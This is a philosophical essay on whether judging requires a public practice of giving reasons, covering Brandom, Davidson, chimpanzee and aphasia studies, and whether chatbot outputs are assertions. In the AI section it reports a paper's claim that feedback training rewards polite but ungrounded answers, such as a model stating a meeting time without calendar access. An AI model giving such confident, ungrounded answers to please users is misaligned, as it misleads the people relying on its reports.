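In *Making It Explicit*, one way to challenge a claim is to assert something incompatible with it. If a clerk says that a bridge is closed and a farmer says that it is open, each has challenged the other. If a challenge suspends a speaker's entitlement until she answers it, neither is entitled to their claim. Each can also challenge any reason the other gives. The stalemate could spread to every claim, and then no one could license others to infer anything from what they say.

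Brandom prevents this by holding that some challenges are inappropriate. People treat a claim as in order until someone raises a specific question about it, and a challenge may itself need justification. If the farmer reports a barrier a few yards away, a challenger has to suggest why he might be mistaken, such as bad light or a hidden mirror. So adults remain entitled to their claims even if a child responds to every one with "Why?"

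Determined opponents can still fail to agree. The farmer may insist that the light *was* bad, and the clerk may ask for his evidence. Brandom accepts that demands for reasons have no endpoint fixed in advance. In practice, people stop when they reach a claim that neither wants to question, but the clerk and the farmer may not find one and may go on keeping different scores. This seems a realistic description of some disputes, and it is a problem only for someone who expects the rules of the practice to settle every dispute.

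The clerk and the farmer can also settle their dispute in a better way, by walking to the river. Brandom holds that what they find there has authority over the dispute only because the community gives it that authority. This is a reasonable account of how one of them could win the argument. But if the farmer goes alone, sees the barrier, and changes his mind, he seems to do so because of the barrier, whether or not anybody would ever have held him to his claim.

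### A parrot that reports the weather

Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "It's getting warmer" whenever the temperature rises past 80 degrees. The bird may be as reliable as any person, but it asserts nothing. It can't tell reasons for its remark from reasons against it, or what the remark implies (for example, that the ice will melt sooner) from what it rules out. The same would be true of a recording that plays "The bridge is closed" whenever the barrier comes down.

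Brandom holds that understanding a claim means knowing what would justify it and what it could help to justify. This understanding comes in degrees. Adults come to treat a child's remarks as assertions only gradually, as she learns what she would have to say to support them and what else they commit her to.

The example shows convincingly that reliably producing the right words in the right circumstances isn't enough for assertion, and it is hard to see how it could be enough for judgement. It doesn't show that judging requires a public practice. The parrot lacks *two* things, an ability to treat one thing as a reason for another and a place among speakers who hold each other to their claims. Either lack could explain why it has made no judgement. To find out which one matters, we need a creature that has the ability without the place, such as the castaway who has lived alone since infancy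 and finds her rope bridge cut. (A chatbot that supplies reasons on request would be a different test again.)

### From speech to thought

Michael Dummett had already argued that judgement should be explained by assertion. In a passage that Brandom quotes, he wrote that judgement "is the interiorization of the external act of assertion". He reasoned that we can explain a black armband as a conventional expression of grief because people also express grief in non-conventional ways, such as weeping. If armbands were the only expression of grief, the explanation would be circular, since we could not say what state they expressed without mentioning armbands. Dummett thought that asserting is a conventional act and that nothing else expresses judgement in the way that weeping expresses grief, so explaining assertion as the expression of a judgement would also be circular.

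But people seem to express judgements without conventions, as when the driver turns his lorry round or the castaway walks back from the gorge to look for another way across. Dummett could object that turning round does not reveal exactly what the driver has judged, since he might think the bridge is closed, or merely unsafe, or might have remembered an errand. But weeping is no more precise, because people also weep from relief or from chopping onions. And if Davidson was right that assertion isn't governed by a convention, one of the argument's premises is false.

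It is also hard to say what an inward assertion would be. On Brandom's account, a judgement would presumably add to the claims a person is prepared to assert. But a spy who finds that the bridge is closed may be prepared to assert only that it is open. We could say that she would assert that it is closed if she spoke sincerely. But speaking sincerely means saying what one takes to be true, and taking something to be true is what we wanted to explain. A better reply is that the spy relies on the bridge being closed when she plans her escape. This is plausible, but it explains her judgement by its role in her thinking, not by anything she would say to others.

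Wilfrid Sellars, whose discussion of endorsement strongly influenced Brandom, connected thought with speech through a story in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". He imagined ancestors of ours who could talk about public objects and about what people's words meant, but had no notion of inner thoughts. To explain how people could often behave intelligently while saying nothing, a genius called Jones proposed that silent episodes resembling speech go on inside them, and that talking aloud is the last stage of a process that begins with these episodes. He called the episodes thoughts. His neighbours first used the theory to explain each other's behaviour, and later learned to report their own thoughts without having to observe themselves.

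In this story, people understand thought by comparing it with speech, even though thought causes speech. Sellars kept the order of understanding separate from the order of causation. Physicists similarly explained gases by comparing molecules with tiny bouncing balls, but gases contained molecules before anyone made the comparison. Jones's neighbours were presumably also thinking before he introduced the concept of thought to them.

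So even if Sellars was right that we get our concept of judgement from assertion, it doesn't follow that judging depends on asserting. He also believed that thought itself depends on language, and wrote in the same essay that all awareness of facts is "a linguistic affair". But the story of Jones doesn't establish this, since it starts with people who already speak.

### Someone stranded alone

The claim that judging requires a public practice of giving reasons could mean at least three things:

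- *The public-move thesis*: every judgement is itself a move in such a practice.
- *The acquisition thesis*: a person can judge in private, but only if she first acquired the ability by taking part in such a practice.
- *The expressibility thesis*: a judgement must answer to standards that such a practice *could* put into words, whether or not one exists.

A sailor shipwrecked at thirty could, after a year alone, examine a rope bridge, judge that it won't hold her, and die without telling anyone. She would have made no public move, so if she judged anything, the thesis that judging requires a public move is false. Its defenders might say that she challenges and answers herself, but that exchange is no more public than a daydream. They might instead say that her old shipmates would hold her to her judgement if they knew of it, but then they are no longer claiming that she actually made a public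 move. Brandom's theory doesn't seem to need the thesis, because a person can be prepared to assert something without ever asserting it.

The sailor is no problem for the acquisition thesis, since she spent thirty years among people who asked her for reasons. The castaway is the test case, because the thesis implies that she doesn't judge that the rope bridge no longer holds, however sensibly she behaves. Brandom's theory seems to require at least this much, because it replaces belief with commitments, which are social statuses, and the castaway has never had one.

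The acquisition thesis may well be partly true as a claim about human development. A child who survived without company would probably reason badly. But the child would also lack affection, teaching and much else, which may explain the bad reasoning, and someone who reasons badly still judges. The philosophical claim is that nothing could count as judging without a public practice of giving reasons.

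Both women satisfy the expressibility thesis. If a visitor watched the castaway long enough, he could put into words her reason for thinking that the bridge won't hold, which is that the rope is cut. The thesis still excludes the parrot and the recording, because neither treats anything as a reason. But it requires only that somebody could state the standards a judgement has to meet. This is compatible with a functional account, on which judgements respond to evidence and serve as premises, so the dispute is about the acquisition thesis.

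The main argument for that thesis comes from Wittgenstein's remarks on private rules. If a person on her own is the only judge of whether she has followed a rule correctly, then whatever seems right to her is right, and it makes no sense to speak of "right" at all. Judging is something that a person can get wrong. So, the argument goes, the castaway needs other people who can disagree with her. (Davidson gave a separate argument that belief requires language, and research on animals bears on this question as well.)

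She may not need them. Suppose she had looked at the bridge in poor light, taken it to be sound, and put her weight on it. The rope would have broken, however sound the bridge had seemed to her. Brandom can reply that a breaking rope frustrates people but does not by itself show that they made a mistake. A stone rolling downhill also meets obstacles, and it makes no mistakes. This is a fair reply, so something about the castaway must explain why her response was *supposed* to match the state of the rope. Millikan would explain this by the proper function of the mechanisms that form her beliefs. Brandom thinks only a social practice can supply such a standard, so we need to ask whether it does this any better than proper function does.

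### Who recognises the first move?

One objection to Brandom's theory is that it is circular. On his account, an assertion licenses further assertions, and a speaker defends it by making more assertions, so anyone who didn't already know what an assertion is would learn little from this. Brandom acknowledged that the idea of a licence alone "takes us around in a rather small circle". He therefore explains licences and duties by how a community responds to what people say. For example, recognising the clerk's authority means letting the driver refer a challenge to her.

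A harder problem is that scorekeeping may itself require judging. The farmer treats the clerk as committed to the closure. If this means that he *judges* her to be committed, and every judgement requires a scorekeeper, then someone must keep score of the farmer's judgement, someone else must keep score of that scorekeeper's judgement, and so on, so nobody could ever have made the first judgement.

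The natural reply is that treating someone as committed is at bottom a practical skill, not a judgement. In Brandom's example, the members of a tribe can treat an action as forbidden simply by punishing anyone who does it. Likewise, a child learns to protest when a playmate goes back on what he said long before she has any concept of commitment. The practice of giving reasons and the ability to judge could then develop together.

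This answers the charge of regress, but it makes the acquisition thesis harder to defend. If the villagers can treat remarks as in order or out of order without first making judgements, perhaps the castaway can treat a cut rope as a reason to turn back in the same practical way. She tests the knots, stops relying on the bridge when one gives way, and looks for another route. A defender of Brandom would have to explain why people's practical responses to each other can establish standards, but one person's practical responses to ropes cannot. Brandom could say that scorekeepers respond to each other's performances as correct or incorrect, whereas the castaway only responds to her surroundings. But when she reties a knot she tied badly yesterday, she seems to be correcting her own performance.

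Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, questions whether Brandom's basic notions are clear enough to support his theory. Laurier argues that Brandom is wrong to compare commitment and entitlement with obligation and permission, and doubts that commitment is really a normative notion. The exchange about the bridge shows one difference. People are normally permitted to do what they are obliged to do, but in ending B the clerk is still committed to a claim she is no longer entitled to.

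### A village that trusts ravens

Suppose everyone in a village treats a raven on the parapet as proof that the bridge is closed. A villager sees a raven and says the bridge is closed. When a neighbour asks how he knows, he mentions the raven, and the neighbour accepts this. According to Brandom's paper, "a justification is whatever the community treats as one." Brandom compares this with football, where a player is offside because the officials treat him as offside. On this view, the villager is entitled to his claim, and no one in the village can be wrong about whether ravens are good evidence that the bridge is closed.

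Brandom also holds that a sentence's meaning is determined by what people accept as reasons for it and what they accept it as a reason for. He might therefore say that the villagers' sentence doesn't mean that the bridge is closed. But they also use it when they see a barrier, and withdraw it when traffic starts to cross. It is more natural to say that they mean what we do and have a foolish belief about ravens. If every difference over what supports what were a difference in meaning, a visitor who told them that ravens are not evidence that the bridge is closed would not be disagreeing with them.

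Brandom can give part of an answer by distinguishing justification from truth. A villager who has just walked over the bridge can deny that it is closed, while granting that his neighbour's raven entitles her to say it is. But he cannot dispute that the raven is evidence for her claim. Brandom acknowledges that the paper simplifies by assuming that the whole community agrees about which inferences are good.

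*Making It Explicit* drops this assumption. The community's view has no special authority there. Each person keeps score from their own point of view and distinguishes between what others *take* to follow from a claim and what really follows from it. The visitor can say that all the villagers take ravens to be evidence and that all of them are wrong. The villagers can say similar things about him, and everyone can admit that there may be mistakes nobody has noticed.

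This is a clear improvement because it explains how people can have the idea of a whole community being mistaken. But it doesn't explain what makes the visitor right and the villagers wrong. If nothing does, then whatever seems right to each scorekeeper is right for him, which was supposed to be the castaway's problem. If something does, it is presumably the fact that ravens perch on the parapet whether the bridge is open or closed. Then facts about ravens and bridges can set a standard whether or not any scorekeeper recognises it, and a cut rope could set one for the castaway.

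Brandom can still argue that a practice determines *what* a person has judged. The castaway may have judged that the rope is cut, that the bridge won't hold, or only that there is no food this way. Her behaviour narrows this down. If she ties a new rope across the gap and then crosses, her judgement was probably about the bridge and not about food. But she couldn't make some distinctions. An official can close a sound bridge by signing an order, and nobody could judge that it was closed in this sense without some grasp of orders and officials. The acquisition thesis is plausible for judgements of that kind, including the one the clerk, the driver and the farmer were arguing about, but much less plausible for the castaway's judgement that her bridge won't hold.

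## Can animals and people without language judge?

If chimpanzees, which are never asked to defend a claim, can still judge that there is food in a box, then a creature can judge without first learning to give and ask for reasons, and the argument no longer needs an imaginary castaway. Davidson, who denied that any convention turns words into assertions, also denied that a creature without language could believe anything. His argument against belief without language doesn't rely on Brandom's theory of commitments, so it could succeed even if that theory fails.

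### A dog at the wrong tree

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve, stops at the oak and barks into its branches. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson discussed the story in "Rational Animals" (1982) and asked what exactly the dog is supposed to think. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? A person could tell us how she was thinking of the tree, but nothing the dog does seems to settle the question. Davidson also doubted that a dog could think of something as a tree without having many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

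Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, counts such points among Davidson's minor arguments. They show that English sentences may describe a dog's thoughts badly. The dog might think of the oak in a way we have no word for, perhaps as a tall thing that cats escape up. But our trouble describing a belief doesn't prove that the belief doesn't exist. Hans-Johann Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, similarly finds that such arguments help to show how far thought depends on language, and he accepts that animals can have simple thoughts.

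### Davidson's main argument

Davidson's main argument, which he gave in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and developed in "Rational Animals", is roughly as follows.

1. A creature can hope, fear or wonder about something only if it also has beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, it must grasp that a belief can be mistaken.
3. To grasp this, it must have the concept of belief.
4. To have the concept of belief, it must communicate with others in a language.
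5. So a creature without language has no beliefs, and doesn't hope, fear or wonder about anything either.

Davidson supported step 2 with the example of surprise. Suppose a driver expects to cross a bridge and finds a barrier in his way. The barrier might startle a deer too. But according to Davidson, the driver is *surprised* only if he notices a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, which requires a belief about a belief.

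Davidson supported step 4 with an analogy. A man fixed to one spot could not work out how far away things are, but two people standing apart could by comparing the directions in which they see the same object. Similarly, Davidson thought, two people who respond to the same thing and to each other's responses can find that they disagree, and this gives them the idea that one of them is wrong about it. The analogy makes it plausible that communication is one way to get the idea of error, but it does not show that it is the only way.

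Most critics attack step 2. Anything that has beliefs can have false ones, but it doesn't follow that it must know its beliefs can be false. Glock thinks Davidson himself preferred the argument that belief requires the concept of belief, but calls it uncompelling.

Roskies argues that step 2 seems plausible only because "the concept of belief" can mean several things. Psychologists usually test for the concept by asking children to predict where someone will look for a toy that was moved while she was away. Three-year-olds typically fail by pointing to where the toy really is. But they have beliefs and can talk about them, so having beliefs cannot require the concept that this test measures. The concept might instead be something simpler, such as a sense that the world is one way regardless of what anyone thinks. That makes step 2 easier to accept, but there is little reason to think that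 a creature needs language to have this sense. Roskies concludes that Davidson's premises are all true only if "the concept of belief" changes its meaning between them, which would make the argument invalid.

### Correcting an error without the concept of error

Suppose Malcolm's dog circles the oak, finds no scent, hears a rustle and runs to the maple. It has corrected its error, but this leaves open whether it also had to think, "I was wrong."

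Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) against Donald Davidson's view that a creature can't have beliefs unless it understands that they can be true or false. He accuses Davidson and others of confusing what a creature needs in order to represent the world with what a philosopher needs in order to explain how it does so. As a driver approaches a barrier, its image on his retina grows, but the barrier doesn't seem to swell, because his visual system separates changes in the barrier from changes in the light reaching his eyes. Many animals have visual systems that do this, and the results can be accurate or inaccurate even though the animals have no idea of accuracy. This does not by itself show that a dog has beliefs, but it removes Davidson's reason for thinking that it can't.

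José Luis Bermúdez agrees with Davidson on more points. In *Thinking without Words* (2003), he argues that animals can have thoughts and revise them when things don't turn out as they expected. But he holds that nobody can examine a thought, and ask whether the evidence supports it, without a sentence that expresses it. So on his view the dog can change its mind about the cat, but it can't consider whether barking up the oak was reasonable.

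In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) hid food in one of two cups and let a chimpanzee choose a cup. They then offered it a smaller but certain reward in place of whatever was in that cup. Chimpanzees took the smaller reward more often when a screen had stopped them from seeing where the food went. In a second experiment, they never saw where the food was hidden, and they took the smaller reward more often when there were more possible hiding places.

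Although this looks like the awareness of possible error that Davidson demanded, a chimpanzee could make the same choices without thinking about its own beliefs. It may simply expect less from a cup that might be empty, as a driver who isn't sure the bridge is open might take the slower road without reflecting on his state of mind.

The later experiments bear on Frege's distinction between having a thought and judging it to be true. Jones and Call showed the chimpanzees what was in the cup they had *not* chosen, and the animals adjusted their choices accordingly. They may have reasoned, "It's in this cup or that one; it isn't in that one; so it's in this one." Anyone who reasons this way has the thought "it's in this cup" before taking it to be true, so a chimpanzee that did so would have thoughts without assertoric force. But the chimpanzees may instead have tracked how likely the food was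 to be in each place and raised one estimate when the other fell to zero, which requires neither the word "or" nor any equivalent.

### Apples, pebbles and a picture of an apple

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues tested how chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda weigh evidence. Each of the five experiments included between 15 and 23 animals, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

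In the first two experiments, a chimpanzee got a clue that food was in one box and chose a box, then got a clue in favour of the other box and chose again. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the procedure. In the first experiment, the weak clue was a rattle and the strong one was a view of the food through a glass pane. In the second, the rattle was the strong clue and the weak one was a trail of food traces behind the box. Some trials ended after the first choice, so the animals could not tell which choice would count.

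The chimpanzees changed their choice more often if the weak clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract on the research, reports a sample of 15 and a clear difference in both experiments (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, p < .001 each time). The chimpanzees favoured a view of the food over a rattle, but a rattle over a few traces, so they can't have been following a fixed rule about rattles. They might still have gone wherever they felt most drawn to the food. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Live Science, in *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, that a creature can revise its beliefs "without really thinking about the evidence".

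The next two experiments tested whether the chimpanzees kept track of their evidence. In the third experiment, the researchers offered a box with a strong clue, a box with a weak clue and a box with none, and then removed the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue, so they had not ignored that clue when a stronger one was available. In the fourth, they were more likely to switch to a box if they heard a second piece of food drop into it than if they heard the same rattle twice. This suggests that they distinguished new evidence from repetition, though they might also have switched because the box seemed to hold more food.

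In the fifth experiment, 22 chimpanzees chose a box and then saw something that could undermine the clue they had relied on. Some had chosen a box because they seemed to see an apple through blurry glass. The experimenter then showed them either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear screen. Others had chosen a box because it rattled, and the experimenter took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. The chimpanzees abandoned their choice significantly more often after seeing the picture or the stone than after seeing the clear screen or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, p < .001), and the effect was about the same for sights and sounds. In an interview summarised in *The evolution of rationality*, Engelmann said that the animals followed the evidence in about 80% of cases overall and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern.

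The comparison with the leaf rules out the idea that the chimpanzees just disliked having something pulled out of their box. They had to connect the stone with the rattle they had heard earlier. Cathal O'Madagain, who was not involved but had run similar studies with apes, told Live Science that this experiment showed a kind of rationality that the first two did not.

According to the acquisition thesis, nobody can judge without first learning to give and ask for reasons. This is false if these animals judged that the apple was in the box, and on a functional account of judgement they probably did. They took the apple to be there because of what they saw or heard, gave up this view when the evidence changed, and reached for a box accordingly. It is less clear whether they could also use the thought as a premise for other purposes, because every experiment only required them to choose a box.

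### Reasoning after a stroke

Some adults lose most of their language to a stroke. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two of them, S.A. and P.R., who had global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension. Neither could name any pictures aloud. In writing, S.A. named 24 of 60 pictures, and P.R. named two. They could still match many individual words to pictures, but they could not understand sentences.

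S.A. and P.R. then looked at drawings of one character doing something to another and decided whether each event was plausible. They did nearly as well as healthy people of their age. Brain scans showed that healthy people's language areas are active during such a task, but S.A. and P.R. could evidently do it with those areas badly damaged.

Earlier tests found other abilities in the same men. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that S.A. could reason about causes and work out what someone with a false belief would think. In 2005 Varley and colleagues reported that S.A., P.R. and a third man could do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered, although they couldn't follow sentences in which the order of the nouns mattered. If S.A. found barriers across a bridge, we should expect him to judge it closed and look for another route.

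*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, however, reports that people with the most severe aphasia, who score far below chance when matching words to pictures and can't produce meaningful language at all, do badly on reasoning tasks. People like S.A. and P.R., who have mainly lost grammar, do relatively well, perhaps because they can still talk to themselves silently in single words. This possibility is a fair objection to treating them as people with no language. But strokes that destroy more language also tend to destroy more of the brain, so the extra damage may harm reasoning directly.

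There is a similar disagreement about understanding other minds. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* tested 14 people who were gradually losing their ability to produce grammatical speech. These participants watched silent videos about characters with false beliefs and were worse than healthy people at judging whether the endings fitted. How well they could repeat complex sentences best predicted their scores. Grammar may therefore help people to think about beliefs, as we would expect from Davidson's step 4, even though S.A. managed with very little of it.

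The successes count against the view that every judgement involves a sentence, spoken or silent. They don't count against the acquisition thesis, because S.A. and P.R. had spent decades talking and arguing with other people before their strokes, and may have kept an ability that they could only have gained that way.

Testing the acquisition thesis on people would require someone who had never had a language. The study of impaired reasoning includes a woman known as Chelsea, who was born deaf and got her first hearing aids and her first real exposure to language at 32. She did well on several tests of shapes and space, but poorly on tests of reasoning. This suggests that growing up with language improves reasoning, but not that Chelsea judged nothing before she was 32. A person who solves puzzles about shapes is presumably judging how the shapes fit.

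### Treating evidence as a reason

A defender of Davidson or Brandom can accept all these results and still deny that the chimpanzees judged. The animals may respond to evidence without treating it as a reason, as Brandom's parrot does, though much more flexibly.

Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, make this distinction more precise. A gazelle that hears a rustle by a waterhole stops believing that it is safe to drink there. It responds to evidence but needn't think about that evidence. *Reflective* responsiveness requires a creature to recognise something as evidence and assess how good it is. Melis and Monsó propose testing for this without words, by checking whether an animal can respond to an *undermining defeater*, a reason to trust its evidence less. If a driver has a report that a bridge is closed and then sees cars crossing it, he has evidence that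 the report is false. If he learns instead that the clerk who sent the report was drunk, he has reason to trust the report less but no new evidence about the bridge. Melis and Monsó argue that he has to think about the quality of his evidence to react properly to the news about the clerk.

Experiments with dogs show why it is hard to test whether animals judge. In a 2015 study by Akiko Takaoka and colleagues, a person pointed to a container with food, then to an empty one, and finally to the one with food again. Dogs tended to ignore this last pointing, but they followed a new person's pointing. Melis and Monsó suggest that the dogs considered the first person unreliable.

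Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, offer a simpler explanation. The dogs had followed that person's pointing to an empty container, and might just have stopped associating the pointing with food. Niederl and Virányi call this the Acquisition Problem (unrelated to the acquisition thesis). If an animal learns that a source is unreliable through repeated disappointment, its later caution may only be an effect of that disappointment.

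They think "essentially the same complaint" applies to the chimpanzees, because the stone overrides the rattle and doesn't merely cast doubt on it. A chimpanzee that sees the stone can replace the thought "there's an apple in there" with "there's a stone in there", as the gazelle replaces one thought about the waterhole with another. This seems right about the stone but is less convincing about the picture, since a picture stuck to the screen leaves open whether there is an apple behind it. But the chimpanzees may have taken the picture to be the apple-like thing they had seen, and so lost their only reason for preferring that box without thinking of it as a reason.

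A better test would be to observe what an animal does the *first* time it meets a familiar source in an unfamiliar setting. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey and colleagues tried this with two-year-old children, dogs and pigs. One person always indicated the screen with the reward, and another did so only half the time. Then both began to indicate screens in a new way. Neither the children nor the animals trusted the reliable person more. A follow-up study, *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, found that adults do distinguish between reliable and unreliable people. So the test may measure something real, but many two-year-olds already talk, and it would be strange to conclude from their failure that they have never judged anything.

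Niederl and Virányi propose two other tests. An animal could learn that an informant is unreliable by watching another animal lose trust in it, without being let down itself. Or it could learn separately that two tunnels lead to food, that only one of them is opaque, and that a certain person competes for food. The opaque tunnel is better only when the competitor is watching. If the animal chose it the first time this happened, no past reward could explain the choice, and the animal would have combined facts that bear on its choice only when taken together.

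Success would rule out the parrot comparison, but someone who thinks judging requires a public practice of giving reasons could still say that the animal had only combined its information cleverly. If treating something as a reason means being ready to defend it to others, no experiment on a creature without language could show it. But this defines judgement as something chimpanzees can't do, and the definition would need an argument. Schleihauf and Engelmann hold that chimpanzees share the basic capacity to reflect on evidence, and that the public practice improves this capacity. Schleihauf told Scientific American, in *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, that humans are special because "we give and ask for reasons".

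The defender could instead require an explicit thought, such as "this barrier is a reason to believe that the bridge is closed". But as Niederl and Virányi point out, hardly any adult has thoughts like this when responding to reasons. The driver who sees a barrier in his mirror doesn't, and if he still judges that the bridge is closed, a chimpanzee's lack of such thoughts can't show that it judges nothing.

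## Do the outputs of AI systems count as assertions?

Chimpanzees may judge that there is food in a box without ever telling anyone. Chatbots may do the reverse, since they produce fluent statements but it is doubtful whether they judge anything. Suppose a driver asks a chatbot whether he can cross the river at Marsh Lane, and it replies, "The bridge is closed." He takes another road and later learns that the bridge was open. He has reason to complain, but it isn't obvious that anyone made a false claim to him.

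Chatbots run on *large language models*, which are networks of adjustable numbers that take in text and give a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In *pre-training*, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and adjust its numbers until it predicts the next word well. A program can then write by picking a probable word, adding it to the text and repeating. In later training, people or other programs typically rate the model's replies, and developers adjust the numbers again to make the better-rated kinds of reply more probable. The ratings may be based on accuracy, agreement with a set of documents, politeness, or a mixture of these.

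### What the theories of force imply

On Grice's account, the chatbot has asserted that the bridge is closed only if it has the right intentions towards the driver. On Green's account, the chatbot needs no audience, but it must have a belief and intend to make that belief manifest. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point about machines in 1973, writing that asserting involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe".

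Other theories are more favourable to counting the reply as an assertion. Dummett's convention seems to cover it, since the driver reads it as he would read a clerk's. But Dummett also required the speaker to utter the sentence deliberately, and without that condition a recording could make assertions. Millikan's theory of proper functions doesn't require deliberate speech. If people keep using chatbots because the replies are often informative, informing readers may be the replies' proper function.

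On Brandom's theory, the chatbot comes much closer to making an assertion than the parrot that reports the weather. If the driver asks how it knows, it can cite a closure notice and add that lorries will need the northern road. If he sends a photograph of traffic on the bridge, it can withdraw the claim. But there is nobody, or at least nobody easy to identify, whom he can hold to the claim.

Pagin's idea that an utterance can be assertoric for the hearer but not for the speaker fits the case well. The driver believes the bridge is closed partly because he read the reply, whether or not anything in the model amounts to believing it.

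The theories also have to explain why some outputs are not even apparent assertions. If the driver asks for a short story about a flood, the chatbot may again produce "The bridge is closed", and nobody will accuse it of an error. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that people who complain about models "hallucinating" already rely on this distinction, since they mean that a model has presented a falsehood as fact. Reading aloud is another exception because, according to *Assertion and Belief* (2026), the speaker has to say what is printed but doesn't have to know that it is true. So if the driver photographs the rusty sign in the ditch and asks the chatbot to read it, "The bridge is closed" is the right answer even if the bridge is open.

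This is the argument from varied use again, except that the clerk's drawing didn't change with its use. Whether the model is asked for facts or fiction changes how it continues the text, including whether it corrects itself when the driver objects. So part of the difference between claiming and storytelling lies in the system that produces the words, not only in the people who use them.

In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertoric force to different degrees, and he doesn't choose between the theories. His view would explain why people feel that chatbots assert in one sense and not in another. This diagnosis seems right, but the driver still needs to know which conception matters for his purpose. The function of such replies matters most if he wants to know whether he can learn about the bridge from the reply,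 but he needs a conception based on commitment if he wants somebody to answer for the error.

### Descriptive functions and sanctions

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose two requirements for being able to assert. The system must produce outputs with *descriptive functions*, meaning outputs that serve to convey how things are. The agents who deal with the system must also be able to *sanction* it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

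They hold that models with only pre-training fail the first requirement, because their outputs may have no function beyond being statistically probable. If the text so far is a newspaper's April Fool's story about a bridge, the most probable continuation may be a false sentence, and a model that produces it is working as it was trained to. Pre-trained models do produce many true sentences, but only as a by-product of learning to predict what people write, much of which is true.

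Later training can change this. Butlin and Viebahn accept that a model may meet the first requirement if developers have trained it for correctness, or for "groundedness", which roughly means that a source supports its outputs. A false reply about Marsh Lane would then fail by the standard used to train the model.

Not all later training has this effect. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), training on human feedback rewards politeness to users regardless of truth. The paper gives the example of a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar. If the paper is right about the reward, the function of this output is to satisfy the user, so by Butlin and Viebahn's test it isn't an assertion. Yet the paper classifies it as one, and criticises it for claiming knowledge that the model doesn't have.

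The paper probably overstates how indifferent training is to truth. A rater who can check an answer, such as a sum, will often prefer it because it is correct, so training on such questions selects for truth. When raters can't check, as with a stranger's calendar, training may select only for answers that sound right. The outputs of one model could therefore have descriptive functions on some subjects and not on others. Continued use may be another source of function. Williams and Bayne note that people keep using chatbots only because the outputs are informative often enough, which helps explain why the systems continue to exist.

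Butlin and Viebahn hold that even models with descriptive functions fail the second requirement. As Williams and Bayne report it, this requirement has three parts. People who deal with a speaker must keep track of her credibility, she must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for her. People already track which chatbots are reliable, and training on human ratings may make models sensitive to such assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a current chatbot. They suggest that losing credibility would probably be bad for a system only if it were conscious or cared about something in itself or its surroundings.

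They defend the third part with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their reports, but nobody has punished it, and it doesn't seem to be asserting anything.

### Retraining, withdrawal and memory

Retraining a chatbot after complaints looks much like recalibrating the thermometer. The developers receive the driver's error report along with thousands of others, and months later they change the model. A clerk whose manager sends her on a course after a complaint also changes, but she minds the reprimand. The driver also has not sanctioned the chatbot himself, because the developers decide whether his report has any effect.

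Withdrawing a model is more drastic, but it isn't clearly a sanction on the model either. A clerk who is dismissed for repeated false reports loses her wages and reputation, but when a company withdraws a chatbot for the same reason, it is the company that loses customers. Unless the model has interests of its own, the sanction falls on the company, which is a reason to ask whether the company was the speaker.

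Systems with memory are a better test. Suppose the chatbot keeps notes on each user. The driver tells it that the bridge was open after all, and the next time he asks about a road, it checks a second source and mentions its earlier mistake. It is responding to this particular driver's loss of trust, within the same relationship, which is closer to how a clerk responds than retraining is. But a thermometer could keep a log of complaints too, so memory strengthens the case that the chatbot meets the second part of the requirement, but not the case that it meets the third.

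An AI agent with lasting goals would be harder to dismiss as an asserter. Such an agent might plan routes for the depot and lose work whenever the drivers rate it as unreliable. It might check its claims more carefully when its rating falls, and avoid claims that it couldn't defend. This agent would care about its credibility if caring about something means steadily acting to protect it, but its behaviour would prove little if caring requires feeling. Butlin and Viebahn's suggestion that either consciousness or caring might be enough is compatible with the first reading, so their conclusion about simple chatbots may not apply to every agent.

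The requirement also has to be stated carefully to fit human speakers. A saint who is indifferent to his reputation can still tell a driver that the bridge is closed. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that losing credibility is still bad for him, because he wants to help people and can't if nobody believes him. That is a good reply, but it means that a speaker needs only some aim that credibility serves, which is easier for an artificial agent to have than an aversion to disgrace.

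### Walkers, toddlers and chatbots

Williams and Bayne try to do justice to both sides. In favour of chatbot assertion, they cite the function of the outputs, the shifts between stating, asking and pretending, and chatbots' ability to defend and retract what they output. The four objections they set out are that chatbots don't understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, can't track what their hearers think, and don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

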